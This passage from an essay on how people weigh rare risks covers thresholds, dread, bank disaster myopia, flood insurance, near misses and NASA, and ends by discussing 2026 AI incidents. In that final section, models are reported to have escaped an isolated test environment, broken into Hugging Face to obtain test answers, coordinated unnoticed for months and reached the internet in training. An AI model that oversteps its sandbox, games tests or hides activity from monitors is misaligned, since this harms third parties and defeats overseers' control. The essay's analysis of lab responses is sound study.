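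Barron and colleagues saw a similar split among the volunteers who could divide 100 plays between the two buttons. All but one put every play on a single button. This shows that a described risk of 1 in 1,000 can produce opposite decisions with hardly anyone in between. It doesn't prove that the volunteers had thresholds, because anyone who thinks one button is better has a reason to choose it every time.

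Ignoring risks below a threshold probability can be sensible, since nobody has time to guard against every conceivable accident, but it becomes dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. A lab leader with a threshold of 1 in 500 would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, as in the earlier example, or of a hundred million. The leader could also approve 50 such releases one at a time, although together they would carry about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

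Thresholds would also make reactions abrupt. If a new forecast raised the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, this leader might go straight from ignoring the risk to overweighting it. A government that seems complacent about AI could therefore overreact later without changing how it thinks about risk.

### Dread and probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The law students described earlier, who ignored the odds of a gruesome cancer, fit this pattern. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) similarly found in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20, the typical participant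 would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

If governments respond to these fears, they may spend heavily on vivid but very unlikely risks and neglect duller ones that kill more people. People can also harm themselves by acting on such fears. Liang and colleagues recount that in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and substantially more people died on the roads than would have died if those travellers had flown.

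The psychologist Paul Slovic studied which risks provoke this kind of reaction. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reports that people judge a hazard as riskier, and want it regulated more strictly, when it inspires dread. Dreaded hazards seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Nuclear power is the standard example. Slovic also identifies a second set of qualities, which concern how new and poorly understood a hazard seems. An AI catastrophe appears to score high on both, so his work predicts that people who take the descriptions seriously will give it a great deal of weight.

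Liang and colleagues found slight evidence of dread in the village game. Players were more likely to move away after a disaster that struck nearly the whole village than after a small one, even though the risk to each house was the same. But they didn't generally avoid the village where a large disaster could happen. Over the whole game, they chose the two risky villages almost equally often, with 30% of rounds in one and 29% in the other when the losses were lower. Players lost only points, so these results are weak evidence about the fear of dying.

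Some of the older evidence for overreaction is disputed. A 1978 study concluded that people overestimate how often dramatic causes of death such as tornadoes and homicide occur, and underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Pachur argues in *The perception of dramatic risks* that the bias lies in media coverage, not in people's judgements. Even if Pachur is right, people could still overreact by judging a frequency correctly and then ignoring it when they decide what to do. Investors do often overestimate the chance of a market crash.

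The experiments on warnings and the research on dread study very different risks. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that a $15 loss in their game was controllable and hardly dreadful. People seem most likely to underweight a risk when they have taken it many times, gained something each time, and then receive a warning in plain numbers. They seem most likely to overweight a risk when they have rarely taken it and its description is frightening, or when a shocking event has just occurred. People may also ignore a risk if its odds seem to fall below their threshold of concern.

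By these conditions, an AI lab's leaders are more likely to underweight the risk than a newspaper reader is, because they have released models before and profited from them, while the reader mainly knows the risk from news stories. But some lab leaders also find the prospect of catastrophe frightening, and a reader who uses a chatbot every day gains some safe experience too. No experiment has tested how people weigh a dreadful risk with disputed odds against years of safe, profitable experience, so which effect would be stronger is still a guess.

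### Testing warnings about AI on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today or as beneficial. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more than catastrophe did.

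*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, but came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

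These results are compatible because Hoes and Gilardi measured whether a message raised concern, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues measured whether people preferred it to other messages. A warning about extinction could raise concern even if people always preferred a warning about jobs. In other polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI, but the public ranks AI below problems such as war and unemployment.

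Messages about existential risk did poorly, which counts against the prediction that dread will make people overreact. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, but their survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which fits the idea that a precedent helps, though wording or recent news could also explain the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the Second World War.

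Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, and their paper recommends that campaigners start with everyday harms. Their respondents chose between messages, but nobody checked whether they later signed a petition. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which also may not lead to action.

Both studies also tested members of the public, not officials or lab executives. A minister may respond to a warning because voters care about it, whatever the minister thinks of the odds. A lab executive reads the warning with a record of safe releases in mind and a product waiting to go out. The students in Barron and colleagues' late group stood to lose only $15, but they are a closer match for that executive than survey respondents are.

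## How concern fades after a disaster: banks and flood insurance

People who have just lived through a disaster usually take the risk of another one seriously for a while. Economists have studied how long this lasts among banks, whose accounts show how much they could lose in a crisis, and among homeowners, who decide every year whether to keep paying for flood insurance. These cases are only partly comparable to an AI lab's safe record, because the quiet periods studied here followed a disaster. But the studies track real decisions, some of them for a decade or more.

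### Disaster myopia

During the 1970s, large banks in industrialised countries lent much more abroad, and in 1982 several of the borrowing countries had trouble repaying. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, report that eight of the ten largest US banks had lent more than their equity (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) to just five of these countries, including Mexico and Brazil. Three had lent more than twice their equity. US law limited how much a national bank could lend to any one borrower, but it generally treated companies in the same foreign country as separate borrowers, even though their government could stop all of them from repaying in dollars.

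Guttentag and Herring suspect disaster myopia, a tendency to lower one's estimate of the chance of a rare shock as time passes since the last one. They made the basic argument in an earlier paper (1984). They define a shock as a very rare event that could do great damage and whose probability nobody knows well. Flood risk is easier to judge. If a plain floods once every 25 years on average, and the land and climate stay the same, several centuries of records give a good estimate. But an economy can change so much between two crises that the first is a poor guide to the chance of the second.

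When bankers have no reliable figure for the chance of a shock, they judge it by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Examples get harder to recall as the years pass, so the estimate falls, and once it drops below the bankers' threshold of concern, they treat it as zero. They then lend more to borrowers who could all default together and hold less capital against the losses. If most banks do this, the banking system becomes more fragile the longer it goes without a shock.

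Competition can drive out the banks that judge the risk correctly. Suppose a shock comes once in 50 years on average and destroys 40% of the value of a bank's foreign loans. A careful bank would need to set aside 0.8% of those loans every year to cover the expected loss. A rival that ignores the shock can charge borrowers 0.8 percentage points less, and it has a 67% chance of going 20 years without a shock, by which time the careful bank may have lost its customers.

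Guttentag and Herring point out that someone who followed Bayes' rule would also lower the estimate during a long quiet period. Lowering it is a mistake only when the estimate falls too far, as the earlier example of a town with 30 safe years showed.

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove their hypothesis, because when the true probability is unknown, a bank that fails may have underestimated the risk or just been unlucky. They suggest looking for symptoms, such as a bank's failure to estimate how much it would lose in a shock. But a bank that estimates the odds correctly may still take the same risks because it expects the government to rescue it or pays its managers for short-term results.

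### What banks assumed before 2008

Banks use stress tests to estimate what they would lose in an imagined crisis. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's director for financial stability, argues that the crises British banks had imagined were far too mild. Regulators required them to simulate conditions as bad as those expected once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst fall in economic output was 1.4%. In records going back to 1857, the typical 1-in-25-year fall was 3.8%.

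The decade before the crisis was calmer still. From 1998 to 2007, UK growth varied a quarter as much as it had over the long run, and inflation a seventh as much. Haldane calculates that someone who used that decade's data in mid-2007 to price insurance against UK share prices falling by half would have charged about a tenth of what the long-run record implied.

This kind of forgetting can happen even when people remember the disaster. The banks' risk models required large amounts of detailed data, which came mostly from recent years. A banker who remembered the 1987 stock market crash could still have relied on a model whose data left it out.

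Haldane was writing with hindsight, though. The long record includes two world wars, and a banker in 2007 could have argued that the economy had become more stable since then. Guttentag and Herring's point about changing economies partly supports that argument. The argument would justify giving old crises less weight, but it would hardly justify ignoring them.

Haldane also recalls a meeting before the crisis at which officials, who suspected disaster myopia, asked bankers why their stress tests were so modest. One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test, because in a shock that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to save the bank anyway. This banker could imagine the disaster, and if the other bankers thought the same way, a better estimate of the odds would not have changed their tests.

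In *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, Cornand and Gimet (2011) looked for disaster myopia in the accounts of 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk-taking by dividing a bank's liquid assets, which it can quickly turn into cash, by its liabilities other than short-term funding. By this measure, banks took increasing risk up to 2007 and less in 2008 and 2009. They also took more risk when economies were growing quickly and markets were calm. Cornand and Gimet conclude that the crisis shows evidence of disaster myopia.

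The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the test is weak. The ratio rises when a bank relies less on long-term funding, which makes it more vulnerable, but it also rises when the bank holds more liquid assets, which would normally make it safer. The data cover only one crisis, so they can't show whether risk-taking depends on the time since the last crisis. Cornand and Gimet also did not measure anyone's beliefs. Bankers who correctly judged the chance of a crisis might still have lent more in a boom because they had more good borrowers or expected a rescue.

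### How good news can hide a risk

*Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a different explanation, that investors neglect a risk because they have received good news, not because they have forgotten an old disaster. The model assumes that people focus on whichever outcome the latest news has made relatively more likely, and multiply the odds of the other outcome by a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 people follow Bayes' rule, and at δ = 0 they ignore the other outcome entirely.

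Suppose an investor initially thinks a mortgage has a 20% chance of default, then hears three pieces of good news about similar mortgages. In the model, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of default to 0.2/(1 + 3), or 5%. But the good news has made repayment the outcome that comes to mind, so if δ is 0.1, the investor divides the odds of default by ten and puts the chance at about 0.5%.

If the next piece of news is bad, Bayes' rule raises the chance of default to 1.2/5, or 24%. Because the news has now made default more likely, the investor shrinks the odds of repayment instead and puts the chance of default at 76%. After one piece of news, the investor has gone from nearly ignoring the risk to greatly exaggerating it. But if the same bad news had come mixed with 30 more pieces of good news, Bayes' rule would have lowered the chance of default to 3.4%, and the investor would have put it at about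 0.35%.

Gennaioli and colleagues use this to explain why investors reacted little to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in early 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed that September. They also cite research showing that investors before the crisis underestimated mortgage defaults and did not consider that house prices could fall as far as they did. The model was built with such events in mind, so reproducing them is only modest support for it. Unlike Guttentag and Herring's account, it predicts that investors can neglect even a fairly likely loss if recent news points the other way, and that a quiet period without news should not distort their beliefs at all.

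### Investors who expect too many crashes

In most surveys, people asked during a long calm about the chance of a rare crash overestimate it, whereas they should underestimate it if disaster myopia were common.

Since 1989, the economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and professional investors in the United States, asking them to estimate the probability of a "catastrophic stock market crash" like those of 1929 or 1987 in the next six months. *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) found that over 26 years respondents estimated a much higher probability than the historical rate. Their estimates were higher when the financial press had drawn attention to bad market news.

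*Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) compared survey estimates of the risk of a stock market crash with the risk implied by the prices of stock options, which pay out when share prices move far enough. The survey estimates were nearly always higher, by widely varying amounts, and the gap was larger when respondents' written comments expressed negative emotions. People who had recently had an earthquake nearby also thought a crash more likely, although most of these earthquakes were small and irrelevant to share prices.

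These results support the availability heuristic, since bad news and earthquakes both make disasters easier to imagine. They contradict the idea that investors end up treating a crash as impossible. The wording of the question may also raise people's estimates, because it reminds them of two famous crashes just before they give a number.

Corgnet, Cornand and Gandré (2025), in *Can Information Shape Macroeconomic Disaster Risk Perception and Stimulate Investment?*, avoided some of these problems by asking about the past, where answers can be checked, and by paying participants for accuracy. They defined a disaster as a deep and lasting fall in output of more than 10%. Such disasters occurred at a rate of 3% a year in records from 42 countries between 1870 and 2021. On average, 590 members of the French public estimated the rate at 21.8% and 346 finance experts estimated it at 15%, according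 to emlyon business school's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*.

The experiment took place in 2023 and 2024, soon after the Covid-19 pandemic had caused deep recessions. Corgnet and colleagues attribute the high estimates partly to the weight people give to recent disasters, which is what disaster myopia predicts for the years after a shock. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment after a long calm to test whether estimates later fall too low. Shiller's survey is better evidence against disaster myopia in this respect, because it covered the quiet 1990s and mid-2000s as well as crashes.

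### Whether people act on what they say

An estimate of 21.8% a year implies an economic disaster every four or five years. People who save for retirement and take out 20-year mortgages probably don't plan for disasters that often.

Still, the estimates affected choices in the experiment. Participants divided money between a safe asset and a risky one that lost value in a disaster, with the chance of a disaster set at the historical rate. Those who overestimated the rate put too little into the risky asset. Telling participants how often disasters had occurred lowered their estimates and led them to invest more in the risky asset.

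Outside the experiment, the connection looks weaker. *Extreme macroeconomic risk, personal expectations and financial decisions* (Bennani, Berlin and Gandré, 2026) surveyed households in five European countries and gave half of them information about past economic disasters. The households generally rated the chance of extreme events as high, but small changes in these expectations had no systematic effect on their plans to save, invest or borrow. Goetzmann and colleagues found that less money flowed into mutual funds when investors thought a crash was more likely, though a gloomy mood could have caused both.

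Perhaps beliefs mattered more in the experiment because participants had little else to consider. A household also has to think about rent, children and the chance of losing a job. Similarly, a bank's staff might say in a survey that a crash is quite likely but still lend as if it weren't, because the loans are profitable and every competitor is making them.

Cornand and Gimet measured what banks did, while Shiller's survey measures mainly what investors say they believe. Both could be right, so the surveys don't rule out underweighting. But the surveys make it less likely that excessive risk-taking comes from stated estimates that are too low.

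### Flood insurance after a flood

Standard home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods. Homeowners who want cover must buy a separate policy through a federal programme and renew it every year, so the programme's records show how people behave long after a disaster. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) combined these records with data on 643 floods between 1990 and 2007 that led the President to declare a disaster. These floods hit 92% of the counties studied. Gallagher used the number of policies per resident to measure take-up, the share of eligible people who buy insurance, and compared each community's take-up with its level in the year before its flood.

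Take-up was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher a year later. A town with 100 policies before the flood would therefore have had about 109 at the peak. Take-up then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its level before the flood. When another flood hit the same community, take-up rose and fell in the same way.

The jump is surprisingly large because homeowners could already look up their risk. Most communities had decades of flood records, and detailed maps of flood-prone land were public, so one more flood should have added little to what people knew. People also reacted about as strongly to floods that did little damage per person as to those that did a lot.

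Gallagher also studied unflooded communities that received the same local television stations as a flooded one. Stations in markets with a major flood broadcast about three times as many stories about large floods. In the unflooded communities, insurance take-up rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded ones, and stayed higher for six years. Distance from the flood made no difference, although some television markets are hundreds of miles across. People also did not react more strongly when the flooded county had a similar flood history, which would have made the news more relevant to them.

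News of other people's disasters had no such effect in the computer game with safe and risky villages. But those players also saw the rounds without a disaster, whereas television viewers get no regular reports about rivers that didn't flood.

### A learning model with forgetting

Gallagher tested whether homeowners might be learning sensibly from each flood. In the standard model, a person who has seen S floods in t years estimates the yearly chance as

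(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where α and β describe what the person believed at the start. Every year counts equally, so each new one matters less as the record grows. The alternative model multiplies the weight of each past year by a number δ every time another year passes. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in the model of neglected risks.) At δ = 1 nobody forgets anything, and below 1 old floods gradually stop counting.

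For example, if a town has flooded five times in 50 years, a resident who remembers all 50 years and relies only on that record puts the yearly chance of a flood at 10%. A flood the next year raises this to 6/51, or 11.8%, and nine dry years bring it back to 10%.

Suppose another resident also starts with an estimate of 10% but gives each year 80% of the weight of the year after it, so that the whole past counts as about five years of evidence. The same flood raises this resident's estimate to 28%. After five dry years the estimate is 9%, and after nine it is below 4%. The same way of learning leads the resident to overestimate the risk just after the flood and underestimate it later.

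The standard model could not match both the sudden rise in insurance and its quick decline. Models in which people discount older floods fitted better. But Gallagher acknowledges that the availability heuristic would produce a similar pattern. So would people moving house, because newcomers who never learned about the town's earlier floods would behave much like residents who had forgotten them.

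### Other reasons to drop a policy

Migration is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because Gallagher had data on how many policies each community held but not on who held them. About 5.5% of a typical county's residents had arrived in the past year. When the model assumed that people know only about floods since they arrived, it could often explain the pattern without forgetting. Insurance also returned to its old level faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, than in shrinking ones. But counties with high rates of arrival did not differ significantly from those with low rates.

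Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (2012) that policies first taken out between 2001 and 2009 lasted a median of two to four years. That is short for a risk that lasts as long as the house, though a policy that ends because its owner moved doesn't show that the owner forgot the risk.

Price can't explain the jump, because the programme sets its rates nationally and doesn't raise them for a home that has flooded. In Gallagher's data, inflation-adjusted rates barely changed from year to year. Price may still affect who keeps a policy. The programme charges most homeowners 30% to 40% more than the damage it expects, so someone who fully understands the risk could reasonably drop the cover.

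Expected disaster aid might explain why so few people buy flood insurance, but it doesn't explain well why purchases rise after a flood and then fall. Every flood in Gallagher's main data made federal help available, such as cheap loans and emergency cash, and seeing that help arrive should, if anything, make people less inclined to buy insurance. This is an inference from the timing, not a direct test of what people expected.

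The rules attached to that aid are a more serious problem, because many people who receive it must keep flood insurance for three years. Kousky found in 2017 that take-up rose after hurricanes and returned to normal three years later, and argued that the rule caused most of the rise.

In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) separated forced purchases of flood insurance from voluntary ones after Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York City in October 2012. They compared the official flood zone, where land has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, with the band of land up to 250 metres outside it. The details are in the working-paper version, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024).

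| | Inside the flood zone | Up to 250 metres outside |
|---|---|---|
| Houses that Sandy flooded | 87% | 32% |
| Policies per 100 houses in 2010 | 76 | 26 |
| Added policies per 100 houses in 2013 | about 46 | about 17 |
| How long the increase lasted | three years | at least nine years |

Inside the zone, between 50% and 70% of the added policies were of a special kind that the government ties to disaster aid. These policies end after three years, and households must then switch to a regular policy at a much higher price. Most dropped their cover at that point. They may have done so without forgetting the storm, either because it had never changed their view of the risk or because they couldn't afford the new price.

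Outside the zone, no rule required people to buy insurance. Nearly all the added policies were a cheap type that only homes outside the zone could get, at around $400 a year. Petkov and Ortega conclude that many of these residents had their homes flooded for the first time, decided the risk was higher than they had thought, and stayed insured. The increase was closely tied to how many houses in the neighbourhood had flooded. New draft flood maps came out a few months after the storm, but they don't seem to have caused the increase.

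The low price probably helped too, and these results come from one storm in one city. Even so, a change that lasts nine years suggests that concern doesn't always fade. Being flooded may have a lasting effect mainly on people who thought the water couldn't reach them, since the others already knew it could.

The unflooded communities in Gallagher's study are the best evidence that concern fades. Their residents bought insurance after seeing a flood on television, but the effect was gone within about six years. They had no damage, so the aid rule did not require them to buy it, and prices stayed much the same. Some of the buyers may have moved away, which could explain part of the decline.

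### A risk with no first disaster

Disaster myopia begins with a shock, and AI has not yet caused one on that scale, so there has been no surge of concern that could fade. Concern could still rise and fall after an alarming forecast or a smaller accident. The reaction to television news suggests that people can become concerned without suffering the harm themselves, but those viewers saw a flood that had actually happened, so they may not have reacted the same way to a forecast.

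The model of neglected risks applies better to AI because it requires only a starting belief and a run of good news. Each successful AI product could count as good news and lead people to think less about a possible disaster, even if they once took it seriously. The model also predicts that people would overreact if they got enough bad news at once. But a successful product may be weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe, as the calculations about safe releases showed.

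Whether or not there has been an earlier disaster, a lab that spends heavily on guarding against a catastrophe may lose ground for years to one that doesn't. Labs could also repeat the banks' mistake with data. A lab that considered only harms no worse than those earlier models had caused would be relying on a calm period, much as British banks did in 2007. Unlike the labs, the banks could have looked up older crises.

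The homes just outside New York's flood zone are perhaps the closest match for an unprecedented risk, since many of their owners had never been flooded. About a quarter of these homes were insured before Sandy, though this wasn't required. They were about a third as likely to be insured as homes inside the zone and a little over a third as likely to flood, so by this measure they were not badly underinsured. Petkov and Ortega's other estimates put the share insured lower, at a quarter or a fifth of the share inside the zone. Some people evidently respond to a danger that has so far reached only their neighbours. However, these owners had a map showing where the danger was and could buy a cheap policy to cover it.

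First-hand experience of flooding then raised insurance take-up and kept it high. If AI follows the same pattern, the first serious disaster might change behaviour for many years. That change would help little if the first disaster were also the worst, and it could not happen if nobody survived.

The surveys also make it harder to detect underweighting by comparing a decision with the decision maker's own estimate, because people seem to overstate the risk of rare disasters. The French finance experts overstated a 3% risk by a factor of five. If the safety staff in the earlier example did the same when they estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the actual chance would be 1 in 5,000, the point at which releasing the model breaks even. We can't check their estimate, because there are no records for it like the 150 years of records behind the 3% risk of an economic disaster.

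## Why near misses can reassure, and how AI incidents were received in 2026

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. People who have never lived through a disaster may still live through near misses. Because a near miss ends without a disaster, people can count it as part of their safe record, even though one might expect it to convince them more than a numerical warning would.

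### Two readings of the same event

Dillon, in *Close encounters*, gives the example of a hurricane that weakens right before it hits a city. Residents can conclude that the city withstands hurricanes, or that it barely withstood this one. Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, these labels describe how people see a near miss more than what kind it is, and most people find near misses reassuring.

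Both readings can be partly right. Suppose a chemical plant relies on a valve, with a containment wall as backup. The engineers think the valve fails either 1 in 10 times or 1 in 1,000, and the wall either 1 in 2 times or 1 in 100, with each possibility equally likely. Then the valve fails and the wall holds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the wall is the reliable kind rises from 50% to 66%. But the chance that the valve is the unreliable kind rises from 50% to 99%, so the chance of a disaster the next time the plant uses the valve rises from 1.29% to 1.73%.

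If the engineers had already known that the valve fails 1 in 10 times, the same event would have lowered the chance of disaster from 2.55% to 1.74%. So a near miss should alarm people mainly when they learn something new from it about how often danger gets that far. People on a hurricane coast already know that storms come, so they can reasonably feel slightly safer after their house survives one. The first failure of a barrier that everyone trusted is more alarming, because it shows that the barrier is less reliable than they thought.

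### What turns a near miss into a warning

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager had skipped some checks under time pressure. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the outcome differed. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a design flaw ruined it. In the third, the flaw caused a problem, but the mission survived because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, while ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different.

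A second set of studies looked at what people do after a near miss. Students operated a simulated Mars rover for payoffs and decided whether to keep driving and risk damaging its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on wheel failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

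A near miss can lower the decision weight of a disaster without changing people's estimate of its probability. Dillon similarly argues that a near miss changes how dangerous a hurricane seems but not how likely people think it is.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested whether people's interpretation of a near miss could reverse its effect. In three settings, people decided whether to evacuate their home before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. Dillon explains that information about the harm an event nearly caused is enough to make people feel vulnerable.

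Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection against being reassured by near misses. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes related studies in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, acted less cautiously after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane.

Most of these decisions were about imagined situations, and behaviour in real ones is more mixed. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon recounts research finding that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about leaving when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

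Airlines also learn from some near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) covers a study by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen. Using US data from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger. This matches the experiments fairly well, but it qualifies the claim that near misses reassure people, because an organisation that can see how close it came to an accident may well respond.

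### How NASA got used to warnings

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage as early as the second flight, in 1981, but the shuttle kept coming back safely. In January 1986, after 24 successful flights, a seal failed in cold weather and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

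The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had not knowingly broken the rules. Each time engineers found damage to the O-rings, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and used it as the baseline for judging the next case, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Gas had once burned a third of the way into a ring, and officials said they had a safety factor of three because tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the rings weren't designed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

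In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and staff had come to see it as a maintenance problem. So even an actual disaster had not cured NASA of the habit for good. (Investigators study the anomalies that preceded accidents, though, and engineers in any complex programme accept many others that never hurt anyone.)

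### The first AI incident and the August slowdown

OpenAI had written about this sort of danger for years. In October 2023, it described its plans for managing catastrophic risks and called the empirical understanding of those risks "nascent" (OpenAI, 2023). In December 2025, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the best score by OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach a "High" level of hacking ability.

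Seven months later, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with certain safeguards turned off. The models escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped and hundreds took part in the attack. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

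For Hugging Face, this was an actual break-in. It was a near miss only compared with a catastrophe, because the agents were looking for test answers and could have done far more damage with the same abilities if they had had a different goal.

The record before July was also less safe than it had looked, and people cannot learn from near misses they do not notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had been working together for months, apparently without OpenAI's staff knowing. Kahn adds that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

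OpenAI restricted its research straight away and described its measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which now used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

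This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, but the attack was not the only reason it gave. On August 7 the company had said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and its written rules required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the measures as a whole, but Kahn dates the start of the two-week pause to late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The attack therefore probably prompted the pause, and the test results then helped to prolong the restrictions.

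Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks by models that had been given internet access, deliberately or by mistake, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July and August and found three incidents. The two companies affected hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Still, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

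### September 20 and the second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones.

The company had a safety case, a structured argument that this training run was safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the argument rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was wrong and the second held, much like the valve and the wall in the plant.

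OpenAI responded by permanently ending the training run, although it could have taken the episode as proof that its new monitoring worked. On September 25 it also announced a pause in all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models, now without internet access.

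### Learning, or a reaction that will fade

OpenAI had years of written warnings, including its own, and then accepted a costly delay within weeks of being involved in an attack. The homeowners who bought insurance after a flood had likewise always been able to look up their flood risk. But the warnings didn't quite match the event. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which covered the December warning, emphasised that more people might become able to carry out cyberattacks, whereas in July the models attacked a company without anyone asking them to.

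That difference supports the view that OpenAI was learning. Before July, a sensible person could have doubted that models with high scores on hacking exercises could break into real companies, or that an isolated test environment would fail. The attack showed that both could happen. As in the plant example, the first known failure of a trusted barrier should change people's estimates a great deal, so a sharp reaction isn't in itself a sign of panic or earlier neglect.

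OpenAI paused again in September after a less serious incident in which the monitoring worked, even though this was the kind of near miss that reassured people in the experiments. Besides fixing the gap, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner had already called the August pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

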